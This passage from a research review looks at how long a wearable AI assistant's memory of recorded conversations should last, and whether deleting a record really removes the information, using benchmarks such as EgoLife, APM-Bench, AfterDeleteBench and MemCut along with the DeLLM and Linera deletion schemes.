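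However, a device must already be processing sound to recognise a new voice and detect that speaker's consent. Unless Maria asks Tom before she switches the device on, even a strict consent rule would have to allow a buffer of a few seconds, with nothing transcribed or saved until he has answered.

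## How much a longer history improves the assistant's help

Keeping a year of records is worth the risk only if it lets the assistant help Maria more than a day or an hour of records would. Researchers have begun to measure this, mostly by asking AI models questions about days or months of first-person video or conversation. The gain from a longer history depends heavily on the kind of help she wants.

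### Tasks sorted by the history they need

Some help needs no history at all. WSCoach gives a speaker live feedback on unwanted words and discards the audio. It only has to recognise a word as someone says it, so yesterday's conversations would add nothing to the warning. Other tasks reach further back:

| History needed | Example | Smallest record that would do |
|---|---|---|
| None | A warning when Maria swears | Nothing |
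| Seconds to an hour | The surgeon's name, after the waiter interrupts | A short buffer |
| A day | Where she left her keys that morning | That day's transcript or event list |
| Weeks or months, for a known purpose | Whether her migraines follow short nights | One dated line per migraine |
| Weeks or months, for an unforeseen purpose | The surgeon's name, when her mother needs an operation | The name, if the assistant happened to keep it |

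Only the unforeseen questions in the last row make a real case for a long archive.

### Deleted, not found or misread

Suppose Maria asks the assistant which restaurant Tom recommended and gets a poor answer. The assistant may have deleted his remark, kept it but failed to find it, or found it but misread it. A longer retention window fixes only the first problem, and it can make the second more likely because the assistant has more to search.

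Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemLife*, a paper from Meta and two universities, separate the first two failures mathematically. Let Q be the question, A the answer, V the full recording, M the text the assistant wrote from it, and C whatever a search of that text returns. H stands for entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, and I for mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Then:

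H(A | Q, C) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q, M) + I(A; M | Q, C)

The left side is the extra uncertainty from having only the search results instead of the recording. The first term on the right measures what the assistant lost when it wrote or deleted, which is what the recording could add to the written text. The second measures what the search missed, which is what the written text could add to the search results.

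For example, if Tom was equally likely to have recommended any of eight restaurants, Maria starts with 3 bits of uncertainty. The recording would remove all of it. The assistant's summary mentions only "an Italian place", which fits two of the eight, so 1 bit was lost when the summary was written. If the search then returns nothing relevant, all eight restaurants remain possible, and the other 2 bits are lost in the search.

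Misreading doesn't appear in the equation, which covers the information available to the model and not what the model does with it. An experiment by Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memories and Beyond*, gives a rough size for all three failures. Seven people supplied photos and videos from more than six years of their lives and added notes on what each one meant to them. The researchers turned this material into text and put factual questions about it to the same model, GPT-4.1-mini, under different conditions:

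| What the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Only the entries containing the evidence | 85.5% |
| The person's whole history | 72.6% |
| Search results from Mem0, which stores short extracted facts | 46.8% |

When given the right entries, the model still got about one question in seven wrong. Its accuracy fell another 13 percentage points when it had to find those entries in the whole history. Replacing the history with extracted facts lowered accuracy by a further 26 points, through some mixture of discarded detail and failed searches.

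A stronger model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, scored only 3 points lower when it had to use the whole history, so better models may largely solve the problem of finding the relevant evidence. But people had chosen to take these photos and videos, and a pendant that records all day would mix the same evidence with far more irrelevant material.

### What a time limit cuts off

The best-known collection of continuous recordings is *EgoLife* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Six people lived together for a week and planned an Earth Day party while wearing camera glasses for about eight hours a day, producing about 300 hours of video. The researchers wrote 500 multiple-choice questions about each person's week, such as who had last used the scissors.

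One comparison comes close to testing a retention window. The model EgoGPT answered questions about one participant either from a single half-hour segment of video or with a tool that searched everything recorded up to that point.

| Age of the evidence | Half-hour segment | Search of the full history | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 hours | 28.2% | 27.2% | −1.0 |
| 2 to 6 hours | 29.1% | 35.7% | +6.6 |
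| 6 to 24 hours | 26.8% | 38.9% | +12.1 |
| Over 24 hours | 25.0% | 35.4% | +10.4 |

The full week of history made no real difference to accuracy on questions about the last two hours, but raised it by 7 to 12 points on older ones. Much of the benefit appeared within the first day. Accuracy stayed below 40% throughout, but newer models do much better on similar material.

*EgoSelf* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used the same week of video. Its system links each event to the people and objects involved and keeps a short profile of the wearer's habits. It answered 31.3% of questions that needed less than two hours of history and 38.8% of those that needed more than a day. The system could use the wearer's earlier history for both groups, so the difference doesn't measure how much it gained from having more data. The second group may have been easier for other reasons, for example because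 evidence of a habit turns up on several days.

*Persistent Memory for Real-World Egocentric Streaming Video Assistants* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a more direct test called APM-Bench, with 2,719 tasks built from the EgoLife videos and a collection of kitchen recordings. The benchmark groups the videos into series of related sessions, such as several attempts at making a dessert. A session lasts 13 minutes on average, and a series contains 69 minutes of video spread over about two and a half days.

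For 260 of the questions, the researchers let each model see only the two most recent completed sessions. Half of these questions relied on evidence from those sessions and half on older evidence. The models could choose one of four possible answers or a fifth option stating that the evidence was insufficient.

| Model | Evidence inside the window: correct answer | Evidence outside it: recognised as missing |
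|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 85.4% | 59.2% |
| Seed-2.0-Lite | 64.6% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 59.2% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, shown only the last four images | 3.8% | 95.4% |

The right-hand column measures whether models indicate that evidence is missing, not how much help is lost. Gemini's scores on the same 260 questions give an estimate of the lost help. It answered 198 correctly (76%) when it had the full history and no fifth option, but only 111 (43%) with the window.

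That loss is large because half the questions were deliberately made unanswerable. In the benchmark as a whole, 1,249 tasks depend on earlier sessions, and for 926 of them (74%) all the decisive evidence lies within the previous two. An assistant that kept only two sessions would therefore lack decisive evidence for about a quarter of these tasks. Deleting everything at midnight would be more damaging for factual questions, since 45 to 47% of them need information from an earlier day. Only 23% of tasks that someone had left unfinished and then resumed need such information.

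Huang and colleagues had already removed the unrelated hours between these sessions, so "two sessions ago" might mean yesterday. A product that kept only the last half hour of continuous recording would cut off far more than one that kept the last two sessions.

Gemini also answered 41% of the questions whose evidence was gone. A confident wrong answer about Tom's restaurant is worse for Maria than no answer. Huang and colleagues suggest telling the model which period its memory covers. An assistant with a one-week window could then reply that it has nothing from before last Tuesday.

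### What compression cuts off

An assistant can also lose information before any time limit deletes it. In *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied the working memory of language models small enough to run on a personal device. As a model processes a conversation, it stores numbers for every word in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each reply. This cache keeps growing. In the main model they tested, it would take up more memory than the model itself within a month of use, so designers compress it by discarding parts of it.

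To see what is lost when the cache is cut, the researchers wrote 100 conversations of 30 exchanges each, mostly about reminders, weather and shopping. In the third and sixteenth exchanges, the user mentioned something important in passing, such as an allergy, a medicine or an emergency contact. The software then cut the cache to 20% of its size before the user asked a question that depended on that information.

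The model recalled the fact 97% of the time with its full memory and 0 to 1% of the time after compression, whichever of five methods chose what to discard. The arithmetic explains why:

1. A typical conversation filled about 161 blocks of cache, of which the software could keep 32.
2. It reserved about 25 of those for the beginning of the conversation and the most recent part.
3. That left about seven places for everything in between. The best method filled them with the blocks to which the model had paid the most attention.
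4. The blocks containing the important fact ranked between 16th and 59th, so none of them survived.

With that method, keeping 40% of the cache raised recall to 43%, and keeping 80% raised it to 96.5%, but keeping that much saved little memory. Earlier tests had shown better results because the software was given the final question before it chose what to discard. A real assistant would have to choose on Monday, before Maria asks her question on Friday. When Zhu and colleagues provided the question in advance, two of the methods recalled the fact 83 to 87% of the time.

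When the assistant failed, it asked the user for the missing information in 196 of 198 cases, and it never invented a different drug or contact. Gemini did worse on APM-Bench, perhaps partly because a model is more likely to guess when given a list of plausible answers, whereas a question about medicine naturally leads it to ask about allergies.

Zhu and colleagues also had the same model write important facts into a separate list. This recovered 51% of the facts, and the model failed to recognise the rest as worth storing. The researchers suggest that an assistant should confirm each important fact when saving it, with a message such as "noted—allergic to penicillin", so that the user can correct it immediately.

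The conversations were artificial, and information was lost through compression rather than age, so the study doesn't measure the value of a longer window. It does show that a setting labelled "keep for one year" doesn't guarantee that the assistant can use what Maria said on Monday. To remember an allergy, the assistant needs to keep one reliable line of text for a long time, but it doesn't need an archive of the surrounding conversations.

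Ordinary summaries lose details in a similar way. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Memory Capability in Continuous Lifelog Scenario*, compared four memory systems on the conversations of an invented person over a simulated year. Each system received the conversations in order and had to answer every question using only what people had said by then. With the model Qwen-Plus, the results were:

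| System | What it keeps | Multiple choice | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain search | The full transcript | 75.2% | 46.2% |
| A-Mem | The transcript, plus keywords and links | 74.5% | 49.5% |
| MemOS | Summaries, at about 62% of the original length | 70.5% | 39.9% |
| Mem0 | Short facts, at about 35% of the original length | 63.5% | 20.2% |

Answers were worse when compression was heavier, especially when the model had no answer options to choose from. Siri Recap's five-line summaries are far shorter than anything in this test, so they would probably lose even more detail.

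Mem0 also lost facts after storing them. Zheng and colleagues retested it on the questions it had answered correctly at the time but got wrong after processing the whole year. They let it retrieve five times as many entries, all from before the date of the question. It still got only 35% of these questions right, probably because later updates had overwritten the information.

This result is a serious objection to keeping only summaries, but it favours keeping transcripts rather than audio. Zheng and colleagues mention deleting raw data after 24 hours as a sensible option for users. Their conversations were also cleaner than real ones because a language model wrote them. The team had first tried to transcribe the EgoLife audio, but found the talk too sparse and the speech recognition too poor in noisy rooms. A real pendant would have to search transcripts containing speech recognition errors.

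With video, the gap between recordings and summaries is wider. On APM-Bench, Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 69% of questions about earlier sessions when it could replay the video and 48% when it had only text summaries, which were about a million times smaller than the video. When the task was to offer timely help instead of answering a factual question, it scored 47 out of 100 with either format.

### Longer histories are harder to search

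Adding old material can make an assistant worse at questions it could already answer. Huang and colleagues asked three systems the same questions with different amounts of surrounding video. Adding all the footage recorded between the selected sessions lowered accuracy on questions about the past for all three, from 57% to 42% for Seed-2.0-Lite and from 37% to 36% for the least affected system. Accuracy was 20 to 31 points higher with only the necessary evidence than with the selected sessions.

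All four systems in the simulated year also became less accurate from quarter to quarter as their stores grew. Plain transcript search declined fastest, though it started out more accurate than the systems that stored summaries. In the EgoLife videos, Wang and colleagues found that the original search tool located the right events less often as the seven days went on. Their own tool, which used the links between events, people and objects, declined only slightly. Better organisation can therefore prevent some of the loss of accuracy as an archive grows.

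A longer history can also make an assistant worse at answering questions about the present. Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered 53% of questions about the scene in front of the wearer when given only the last four images, but 46% when also given the rest of the current session and stored video from earlier ones. The added history raised its score on questions about earlier sessions from 27% to 38%, so the assistant needs to identify when its history is relevant.

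Searching also takes time. Gemini took an average of 46 seconds to respond when using stored video and 15 seconds when using summaries. Maria could wait that long at home, but not while Tom was waiting for her to reply.

An assistant can sometimes answer questions about habits and preferences better from a small record than from a full one. Zhou and colleagues built a profile that gives more weight to recurrent, persistent and recent preferences. With this profile and a few retrieved episodes, GPT-4.1-mini scored 78 out of 100 on questions about a person's habits and how they had changed. It scored 74 with the whole history, which was about twenty times as long. Predicting what the person would choose in a new situation remained difficult. The main systems scored 57 to 61 on that task, whether they had six years of history or a short extract.

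The assistant still had to process those six years to write the profile. A provider could delete each recording after using it to update the profile, but the experiment didn't test that, because the system could still look up individual episodes.

### Records that the assistant misreads

One of the EgoLife tests changed only the descriptions of the video and kept the search method and the answering model the same. The assistant answered 45.5% of questions correctly with descriptions that people had helped to write and check, and 36% with EgoGPT's own descriptions. Extending the retention window would not close that gap. In one case, EgoGPT linked a person to a blue shirt on the first day, then misidentified someone else in blue as that person later in the week.

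*EgoMonth* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows which kinds of question lose the most accuracy over longer periods. Twenty people recorded parts of their lives over 20 to 120 days, for a total of 301 hours, or about 14 minutes per person per day. Annotators wrote 1,443 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 71.8% across the 14 types of question. People who could rewatch the videos as often as they liked averaged 94.2%, so the videos contained the information needed to answer.

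| Type of question | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|
| The wearer's habits | 84.8% | 97.8% |
| Visual details | 77.7% | 95.1% |
| Where an object was | 67.0% | 96.1% |
| When an event happened | 60.7% | 95.7% |
| How often something happened | 52.0% | 94.4% |

A model can miss several examples of a habit and still recognise it, but its count of events will be wrong if it misses one or counts two views of the same event separately. After four months, Maria could trust "you often sleep badly before a migraine" more than "you have had twelve migraines". Looking at more images didn't reliably improve the counts. One model that looked at 16 images per question counted events more accurately than several that looked at 256.

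Reviewers of Siri Recap have complained more about what the records contain than about how long they last. The Verge found that the recaps were less useful because they left out voice recognition. If one person in the café says "I'll book the table" and another says "I can lend you the deposit", software that can't recognize voices has to work out from context which promise was Maria's. Other testers' complaints about the inaccurate therapy summary and the incomplete earnings-call notes were also about content.

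Keeping those summaries for a year instead of a week would fix none of this. Apple could make them more useful by labelling the speakers, but identifying Tom's voice would reduce his privacy even if the retention window stayed the same. EgoLife's results give a rough idea of the benefit. Training EgoGPT on descriptions of the first day taught it who the housemates were. Its average score then rose from 33% to 36%, and its score on questions about relationships rose from 30% to 34%. Some of that gain may have come from learning about the house and its routines.

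Knowing when to speak up is harder still. Some tasks in APM-Bench required the assistant to offer help unprompted, based on something the wearer had done before. With all the earlier video available, Gemini 3.6 Flash chose correctly between speaking and staying silent 52% of the time, barely better than chance. When the wearer had asked in an earlier session for a reminder under certain conditions, it chose correctly 78% of the time. Maria would get more from asking once to be reminded about the restaurant than from hours of stored video in which the assistant had to guess what mattered.

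### How often people need old information

Benchmark scores are a poor guide to how often a wearer would benefit from a long history, because the researchers chose questions that needed one. Yang and colleagues discarded every question that someone could answer from the previous five minutes, and preferred those that depended on older information. As a result, two thirds of the 3,000 EgoLife questions need information more than two hours old. Chen and colleagues likewise told their annotators to favour evidence from distant parts of the recordings. Such questions are useful for finding weaknesses in an assistant's memory, but they don't represent what a wearer would ask on an ordinary day.

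The few studies of real demand found much less need for old material. Only 6% of the incidents in the Personal Audio Loop diaries involved sound more than a day old, and 12% of VisionClaw requests were for the agent to recall something. Neither study measured ordinary use of a long archive.

The overall benefit of a long history is the share of questions that need it multiplied by the improvement on those questions. In the EgoLife test, access to the full history improved answers to questions more than a day old by about 10 points:

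| Share of questions more than a day old | Overall gain with EgoLife's assistant | Overall gain with a perfect assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.6 points | 6 points |
| 20% | 2.1 points | 20 points |
| 50% | 5.2 points | 50 points |

The last column is for a hypothetical perfect assistant that answers every question about the distant past when it has the history and none when it doesn't. As assistants improve, the benefit of a long archive will therefore depend increasingly on how often people ask such questions, which benchmarks can't measure. People may also ask more of them once they learn that they can get a reliable answer, as may have happened in the VisionClaw trial.

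How often a user asks about something also doesn't show how much it matters. Maria might ask about last month's restaurants fifty times and about a drug allergy only once, but the allergy would still matter more. Supporters of a long archive can fairly argue that averages hide such cases. But a short list could easily cover the obvious ones, such as allergies, medicines and emergency contacts. The argument for keeping everything depends on important facts that nobody would have thought to list, and none of these studies measured how often those come up.

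### An experiment with randomly assigned windows

None of these studies gave ordinary wearers different retention windows and compared how well the assistant served them. A field experiment could do this by randomly assigning participants to have their transcripts kept for one hour, one day, one week or one year. Everyone would use the same device, model and search tool, and could save individual items by hand, as most short-window products allow. The groups would differ only in what the assistant deletes by default.

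The trial would have to last about a year, because on the first day nobody has an archive and the groups are identical. The main comparison would use the final three months. Participants would rate each answer as helpful, wrong or missing. They would also keep a short diary of times when they needed something from the past but didn't ask, since people soon stop asking for things they know the device has deleted.

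A few hundred participants could be enough for such a trial. If one group gets helpful answers to 80% of its requests to recall something, detecting a rise to 85% in another would take about 900 requests per group by the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference). VisionClaw's users made about 1.2 such requests a day, or roughly 110 in three months. But requests from the same person tend to succeed or fail together. Allowing for a modest correlation of 0.05 raises the number needed to about 5,700 requests, or just over 50 people, per group. Ordinary wearers may ask less often than VisionClaw's developers did, so 300 participants in total would be safer than 200.

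For each poor answer, the researchers should record whether the assistant had deleted the information, failed to find it or misread it. In the one-year group they could check this by giving the assistant the relevant passage and asking again, as Zhou and colleagues did. The product would need better search if most failures then disappeared, and a better model or more accurate records if most remained, but longer retention would not help in either case.

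A few hundred people would still be too few to measure rare emergencies. The researchers could instead have participants mention harmless test facts in passing, such as an invented locker number, and ask the assistant for them after an hour, a day, a week and several months. This would repeat the allergy study with real speech, background noise and months of unrelated conversation.

The participants' friends and colleagues would also have to agree to be recorded. Before each participant starts recording, the researchers could tell these people which retention window applies and note how many refuse. If Tom would accept a one-day window but not a one-year window, the longer archive would contain none of his conversations, and Maria might get less help from it.

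The comparison between one week and one year would matter most for the dispute over long archives. If the one-year group did better mainly on the test facts and rarely asked about anything older than a week, a short list of saved facts could replace most of the archive. If its members often got useful answers to questions nobody could have foreseen, that would support keeping a long archive, and supporters currently lack such evidence.

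## Whether deleting a record removes the information

A retention window protects people only if deleting a record also removes the information it contained. Supporters of short buffers and of summaries assume that it does, as do supporters of a long archive when they say that Maria can delete whatever she regrets keeping. In 2026 several research teams tested this assumption, mostly on text-based assistants with long-term memory, and found that the information often remained when the assistant deleted only the original record.

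### One remark, five records

On Monday, Tom tells Maria that their friend Nadia has moved to Lyon. Maria's assistant keeps transcripts, extracts facts from them and writes a summary every Sunday, so by Sunday night it has stored the remark in five forms. Nadia then asks Maria to keep the move quiet because a former partner is looking for her, and Maria deletes the line from the transcript.

| Record | What it contains | After Maria deletes the transcript line |
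|---|---|---|
| Transcript line | "Nadia's moved to Lyon" | Gone from the app |
| Extracted fact | "Maria's friend Nadia lives in Lyon" | Unchanged |
| Weekly summary | "Tom had news of Nadia, who is now in Lyon" | Unchanged |
| Embedding | Numbers representing the line's meaning | Hidden from searches, but often still on the disk |
| Backup | All of the above, as of Sunday night | Unchanged until the provider erases it |

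The extracted fact, the summary, the embedding and the backup that remain after a record is deleted are called deletion residue. If Maria's flatmate picks up her phone and asks where Nadia lives, the assistant can still answer from the extracted fact or the summary. The embedding and the backup are harder to reach, but someone who breaks into the provider's storage could read them.

Deleting all five records might not be enough either. Suppose Maria's calendar shows she is staying with Nadia on the 9th, and her email contains a train ticket to Lyon for that day. Neither record mentions the move, but together they reveal it.

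Well-known chatbots have similar problems. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked ChatGPT to forget a fact and ChatGPT repeated it in the next exchange. Copilot removed a fact from its saved memories but used it again because it was still in the chat history. A Gemini user could delete every message that mentioned Paris, but Gemini's remaining replies still showed where the user lived. These are single examples, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

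*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a larger scale, testing six memory systems on 50 long generated conversations that contained 135 requests to forget something. Each conversation also had a version without the requests, so that a system couldn't get credit for forgetting something it had never stored. The tests checked whether the information was gone, whether indirect questions or role play could still extract it, and whether unrelated memories survived. No system fully carried out more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%). Some left the information easy to retrieve, and others deleted far more than the user had asked.

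### Recovering a secret from a summary

Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, used a control group to show that recovered secrets came from leftover records and not from lucky guesses. For each of 200 invented people, they created two copies of the same assistant:

1. One copy received a message containing a secret code. The other received a neutral message instead.
2. Both copies stored their messages and built a summary from them.
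3. The software deleted the original message from each copy and checked that it was gone.
4. The researchers asked each copy for the code.

With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the copies that had seen the code gave it correctly in 136 of 200 cases (68%), while the copies that had never seen it did so in none. For a second set of 200 people, with unfamiliar wording and types of secret, the numbers of correct answers were 128 and 0. When the assistant kept only the original messages and no summary, deletion worked every time.

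The "summary" in this experiment was all the messages joined together, so it kept whatever they contained. The 68% therefore measures how readily the model revealed a secret that was still in its memory, not how often an ordinary summary would preserve one.

Saleh and colleagues also tested codes that were no longer stored whole. Each code consisted of a region, a word and a number, stored in separate records along with the rule for joining them. Three models rebuilt the full code in 62 to 99% of cases. When the number was missing, none could rebuild the full code, but they still revealed the other two parts in most cases.

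Answering a question can also put a secret back into memory. After Qwen had worked out a code, it gave the code again in a new session in all 76 cases when the system saved its answer, compared with 64 of 76 when the system saved nothing. The other two models showed no clear effect. A filter that stops the assistant from saving the secret again would prevent this, but it wouldn't remove existing copies.

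Anyone who audits a product should also read the assistant's replies. In one test, the scoring program recorded that two models never recovered the secret, although about three quarters of their replies contained it. The models had put it in a different field from the one the program checked.

### Five ways to delete

To find out how often real summaries keep a secret, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, hid random tokens such as "XQ7-VIOLET-3829" in chat histories. A language model reduced each chat to its key facts. The researchers then deleted the tokens in five increasingly thorough ways and tried to extract them by asking directly, asking indirectly and posing as a developer. These are the results for the model Gemma 3 12B:

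| Deletion mode | What the system does | Tokens still recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| None | Leaves everything in place | 21% |
| Original only | Removes the token from the original messages | 21% |
| Original and re-summarise | Also rewrites the affected summaries from the cleaned messages | 0% |
| Full purge | Removes the token from every record and recomputes the embeddings | 0% |
| Redaction | Replaces the token with "[REDACTED]" in every record | 0% |

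The last column is the Forgetting Residue Score, written here as a percentage. Chen and colleagues calculate the share of tokens that someone can still extract from the original messages, do the same for the summaries, and take the higher figure:

FRS = max(residue in originals, residue in summaries)

After the system cleaned only the originals, the figure was 0% for the originals and 21% for the summaries. Averaging them to about 10% would make the deletion look half successful, even though the summaries were as revealing as before.

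The score starts at only 21% because the model had left most of the tokens out of its summaries. In a larger test with 500 chat histories, storing key facts instead of full messages cut successful extraction from 73% to 29%. Summarising therefore protects some secrets but creates copies of others that a simple deletion will miss.

Nadia's move would probably survive more often than a random token, because a summary is supposed to keep that kind of news. Everyday secrets did survive more often in *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026), which planted 71 remarks in long conversations, such as a new door code and the name of the building's manager. The model copied the exact secret into its own notes in 60 cases. The deletion test by Chen and colleagues was also small, with 50 chat histories, and counted only exact copies of the token, so it would have missed a paraphrase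 of Nadia's news.

### What stays on the disk

Many databases that store embeddings use soft deletion, which marks an entry so that searches skip it but leaves its embedding in the file. This keeps searches fast, because the index links each entry to its neighbours and removing an entry would break those links.

In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) deleted 500 of 5,000 entries from one such database, ChromaDB, and recovered all 500 from the index file. They then used a program, Vec2Text, to turn the numbers back into words. Vec2Text generates a sentence, compares its embedding with the target and revises the wording until the two are close. From 98 deleted entries about living people, it recovered 46% of the places and 26% of the personal names. An embedding might therefore reveal a place name such as "Lyon".

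The method for reconstructing text from deleted records needs access to the storage files, and it didn't always work. With shorthand notes from intensive care, the reconstructed text barely resembled the original. But the deleted numbers were still in the file, so someone could try again later with a better program, using either that file or an old backup.

The deleted text itself can also remain. Ameur and colleagues gave Mem0 six messages containing three secrets, then asked it to delete everything about two topics. It removed three memories, and its active memory no longer mentioned the secrets. All three secrets were still in its database files, partly because Mem0 keeps a history that includes the text of deleted memories.

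Jawahar, Maggioni and colleagues set a much stricter standard in *Retention You Can Predict, Scope and Delete* (2026). After a deletion, their experimental store is byte-for-byte identical to one that never held the item. So far the store holds at most 64 simple items, far fewer than an assistant needs.

### Facts that no single record contains

Maria's calendar entry and train ticket are hard to delete because neither looks like a record of Nadia's move. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *MEMCUT*, using 456 invented secrets in 15 stories, each covering one to three months of messages about work, family and friends. They labelled every message that stated a secret and every combination of other messages that would reveal it.

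Let D be the messages that state the secret, and X the messages the assistant deletes. Let S be any smallest combination of the other messages that reveals the secret. The assistant has forgotten the secret if

D ⊆ X, and X ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every S

Removing a piece of information requires deleting every record that states it directly and at least one record from every combination that reveals it. Suppose a calendar entry reveals the city when read with either a train ticket or a restaurant booking in Lyon for the same evening. Deleting the calendar entry breaks both combinations, but deleting only the ticket leaves the calendar entry and the booking, which together still reveal the city.

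Each secret in MemCut had about eight supporting messages, which formed 16 such combinations on average. Deleting three well-chosen messages was usually enough to break them all. No single supporting message revealed a secret, but a model that saw them together answered 96 to 99% of the questions correctly.

Zhang and colleagues measured recovery in two ways after each deletion. They asked the assistant about the secret in the normal way, so that it had to search its own memory, and they gave the same model all the surviving records connected with the secret. The table shows the ranges for four models using the simplest memory, which stores every message word for word:

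| What the assistant deleted | Answered by its own search | Answered from the surviving records |
|---|---|---|
| Only the messages stating the secret | 57–60% | 96–99% |
| Those, plus the ten closest matches in a search | 19–23% | 59–62% |
| Those, plus ten that a language model chose from the twenty closest | 8–11% | 41–46% |

Across all five memory designs, 85 to 99% of the secrets were still recoverable after the simplest deletion, and 39 to 76% after the most careful one.

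Deletion was better at stopping the assistant from mentioning a secret than at removing it from the records. If Maria asked her assistant where Nadia lived, it might say it didn't know, and she would think the information was gone. Someone who copied the records and searched them more thoroughly could still find it. The assistant missed the evidence because it searched for messages resembling the request, and a train ticket doesn't resemble "Nadia has moved to Lyon". The twenty closest matches contained only about half of the supporting messages.

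The researchers wrote a trail of evidence for every secret in MemCut. The results therefore show what happens when such a trail exists, but not how many facts in a real person's life have one.

Pictures can leave a trail too, which matters for smart glasses and for assistants that record the screen. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *MEMLEAK*, deleted the text of 300 facts about invented people and asked a model that can interpret images to work out each fact from what was left:

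| What the model could see | Facts recovered |
|---|---|
| The images attached to the deleted fact | 48.7% |
| Only images attached to other facts | 12.0% |
| Only the text of other facts | 18.3% |
| Images of unrelated people | 0.3% |
| Nothing | 0% |

One deleted fact was that a person liked diving in warm tropical water. None of the person's remaining pictures showed this directly, but they included a diving watch, a coral reef and a tropical coast. Facts about location were the easiest to recover from other pictures, at 17%. Of the 36 facts that leaked through other pictures, 17 could not be recovered from the remaining text, so a provider that checked only text would have missed them. The pictures were artificial, but stock photographs gave a similar overall recovery rate of 10.6%.

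### Deleting everything that came from a record

An assistant can find copies more reliably if it notes where each record came from. Ohrimenko built a system called DeLLM that does this. Whenever the model writes something, DeLLM records which earlier messages were in the model's context. These links form a graph. To delete a message, DeLLM follows the links forward from it and also deletes everything they lead to.

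In Maria's case, the extracted fact and the weekly summary both come from the transcript line. If the assistant later uses the summary to write a profile of her friends, the profile comes from that line too. Deleting the line would also remove the fact, the summary and the profile, even if the profile said only that Maria had "a friend in France".

Ohrimenko tested DeLLM on 100 invented people, each of whom told the assistant ten facts and then asked it to forget one. An ordinary assistant with a memory still answered at least 96% of questions about the fact it had been asked to forget. DeLLM answered 2.5% of those questions and all of the questions about the other facts. When Saleh and colleagues deleted or rebuilt every summary that drew on a deleted message, recovery of the deleted information fell to zero. However, their software had a complete record of where everything came from, which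 a commercial product might not have.

The drawback is that the system treats everything in the model's input as a source, whether or not the model used it. If an assistant always rereads the last exchange before replying, each reply depends on the one before it, and deleting Monday's first message would also delete the rest of the conversation. DeLLM avoids this by giving the model at most five relevant messages. This lowered accuracy by five to seven percentage points on one test of long conversations but raised it on another.

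DeLLM also can't connect things the user said separately. If someone mentions that they live in Paris and later that they run beside the Seine, DeLLM doesn't link the two statements, because the model wrote neither. Maria's calendar entry and train ticket would also go unlinked.

### Checking by meaning

An assistant can catch unlinked traces by comparing every remaining record with the deleted fact and removing whatever seems related, but it is hard to decide how close a match has to be. Ohrimenko tested several similarity thresholds on 20 of the invented people. At one threshold, the assistant could still answer 9% of questions about the deleted facts and had lost 14% of its answers about everything else. Deleting as thoroughly as DeLLM required a threshold so loose that the assistant could answer only 26% of the other questions.

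A model that checks each record can do better than a similarity score. Wang and Zhang used a model to check the remaining pictures and remove those that hinted at the deleted fact. The fact could then be recovered from other pictures 2% of the time, down from 12%, but the model removed 21% of the pictures it checked. Each fact had only about six remaining pictures, so each deletion removed between one and two of them. The loss could be very different with thousands of pictures.

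Tracking and checking by meaning find different things. Tracking would remove a profile that mentions "a friend in France", which a search for "Lyon" might miss. Checking by meaning could find the train ticket. Zhang and colleagues found that the number of messages an assistant considers matters more than the number it deletes. In part of their test, considering 60 messages instead of 20, while still deleting only ten, reduced recovery by 13 to 24 percentage points.

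### Destroying the keys

Neither method reaches a backup that the provider can't easily edit. If a record is encrypted, though, destroying its key makes every copy unreadable, including those in backups. Chakraborttii and colleagues encrypted their embeddings and destroyed the keys on deletion, which took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 records and reduced recovery to zero. But if each record has its own key, destroying the key to the transcript line leaves the summary readable.

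Ameur and colleagues solved this with a system called Linera, which makes each record's key depend on the keys of the records it came from:

1. A master key generates a separate key for each original message.
2. When the model writes a summary, Linera computes the summary's key from the keys of everything the model saw, plus a value unique to the summary.
3. To forget a message, Linera changes the master key so that it can no longer generate that message's key, while still generating all the others.
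4. Without the message's key, nobody can compute the keys of the summary, the extracted fact or anything written from them later.

If a record o has sources 1 to m, its key is

k(o) = H(k(1), ..., k(m), u(o))

where u(o) is the record's own value and H is a function that nobody can compute without all of its inputs. Linera doesn't have to find the copies, so the method also works on forgotten backups.

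To compare methods, the researchers assumed that a thief had taken every file and every current key after the user had asked to forget the 71 planted remarks:

| Method | Secrets the thief could recover, at least in part |
|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 70 of 71 |
| A separate key for each record, or for each period | 67 of 71 |
| Linera, counting only the three most similar sources | 13 of 71 |
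| Linera, counting everything the model saw | 0 of 71 |

The most secure version also makes many innocent memories unreadable. Suppose the model saw f original messages, directly or through earlier summaries, when it wrote a memory. If the user forgets a random share p of all messages, the memory survives with a probability of about

(1 − p)^f

If 1% of messages are forgotten, a memory based on four messages survives 96% of the time, and one based on 100 messages only 37% of the time. In the experiment, the model summarised whole conversations and reread older summaries, so a typical memory depended on about 180 messages, and forgetting 1% of messages destroyed 73% of the memories. When the model instead took notes on four messages at a time, only 3.8% of the memories were lost, and the assistant also answered questions better.

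Linera can restore most of what is lost by writing new summaries from the surviving messages. With whole-conversation summaries, the assistant's score on questions it should still have been able to answer fell from 27.8 to 13.8 out of 100 and returned to 27.9 after Linera rewrote the summaries. This requires the original messages, so an assistant that soon discards both the audio and the transcript, as Siri Recap does, would have to edit the old summary or delete it.

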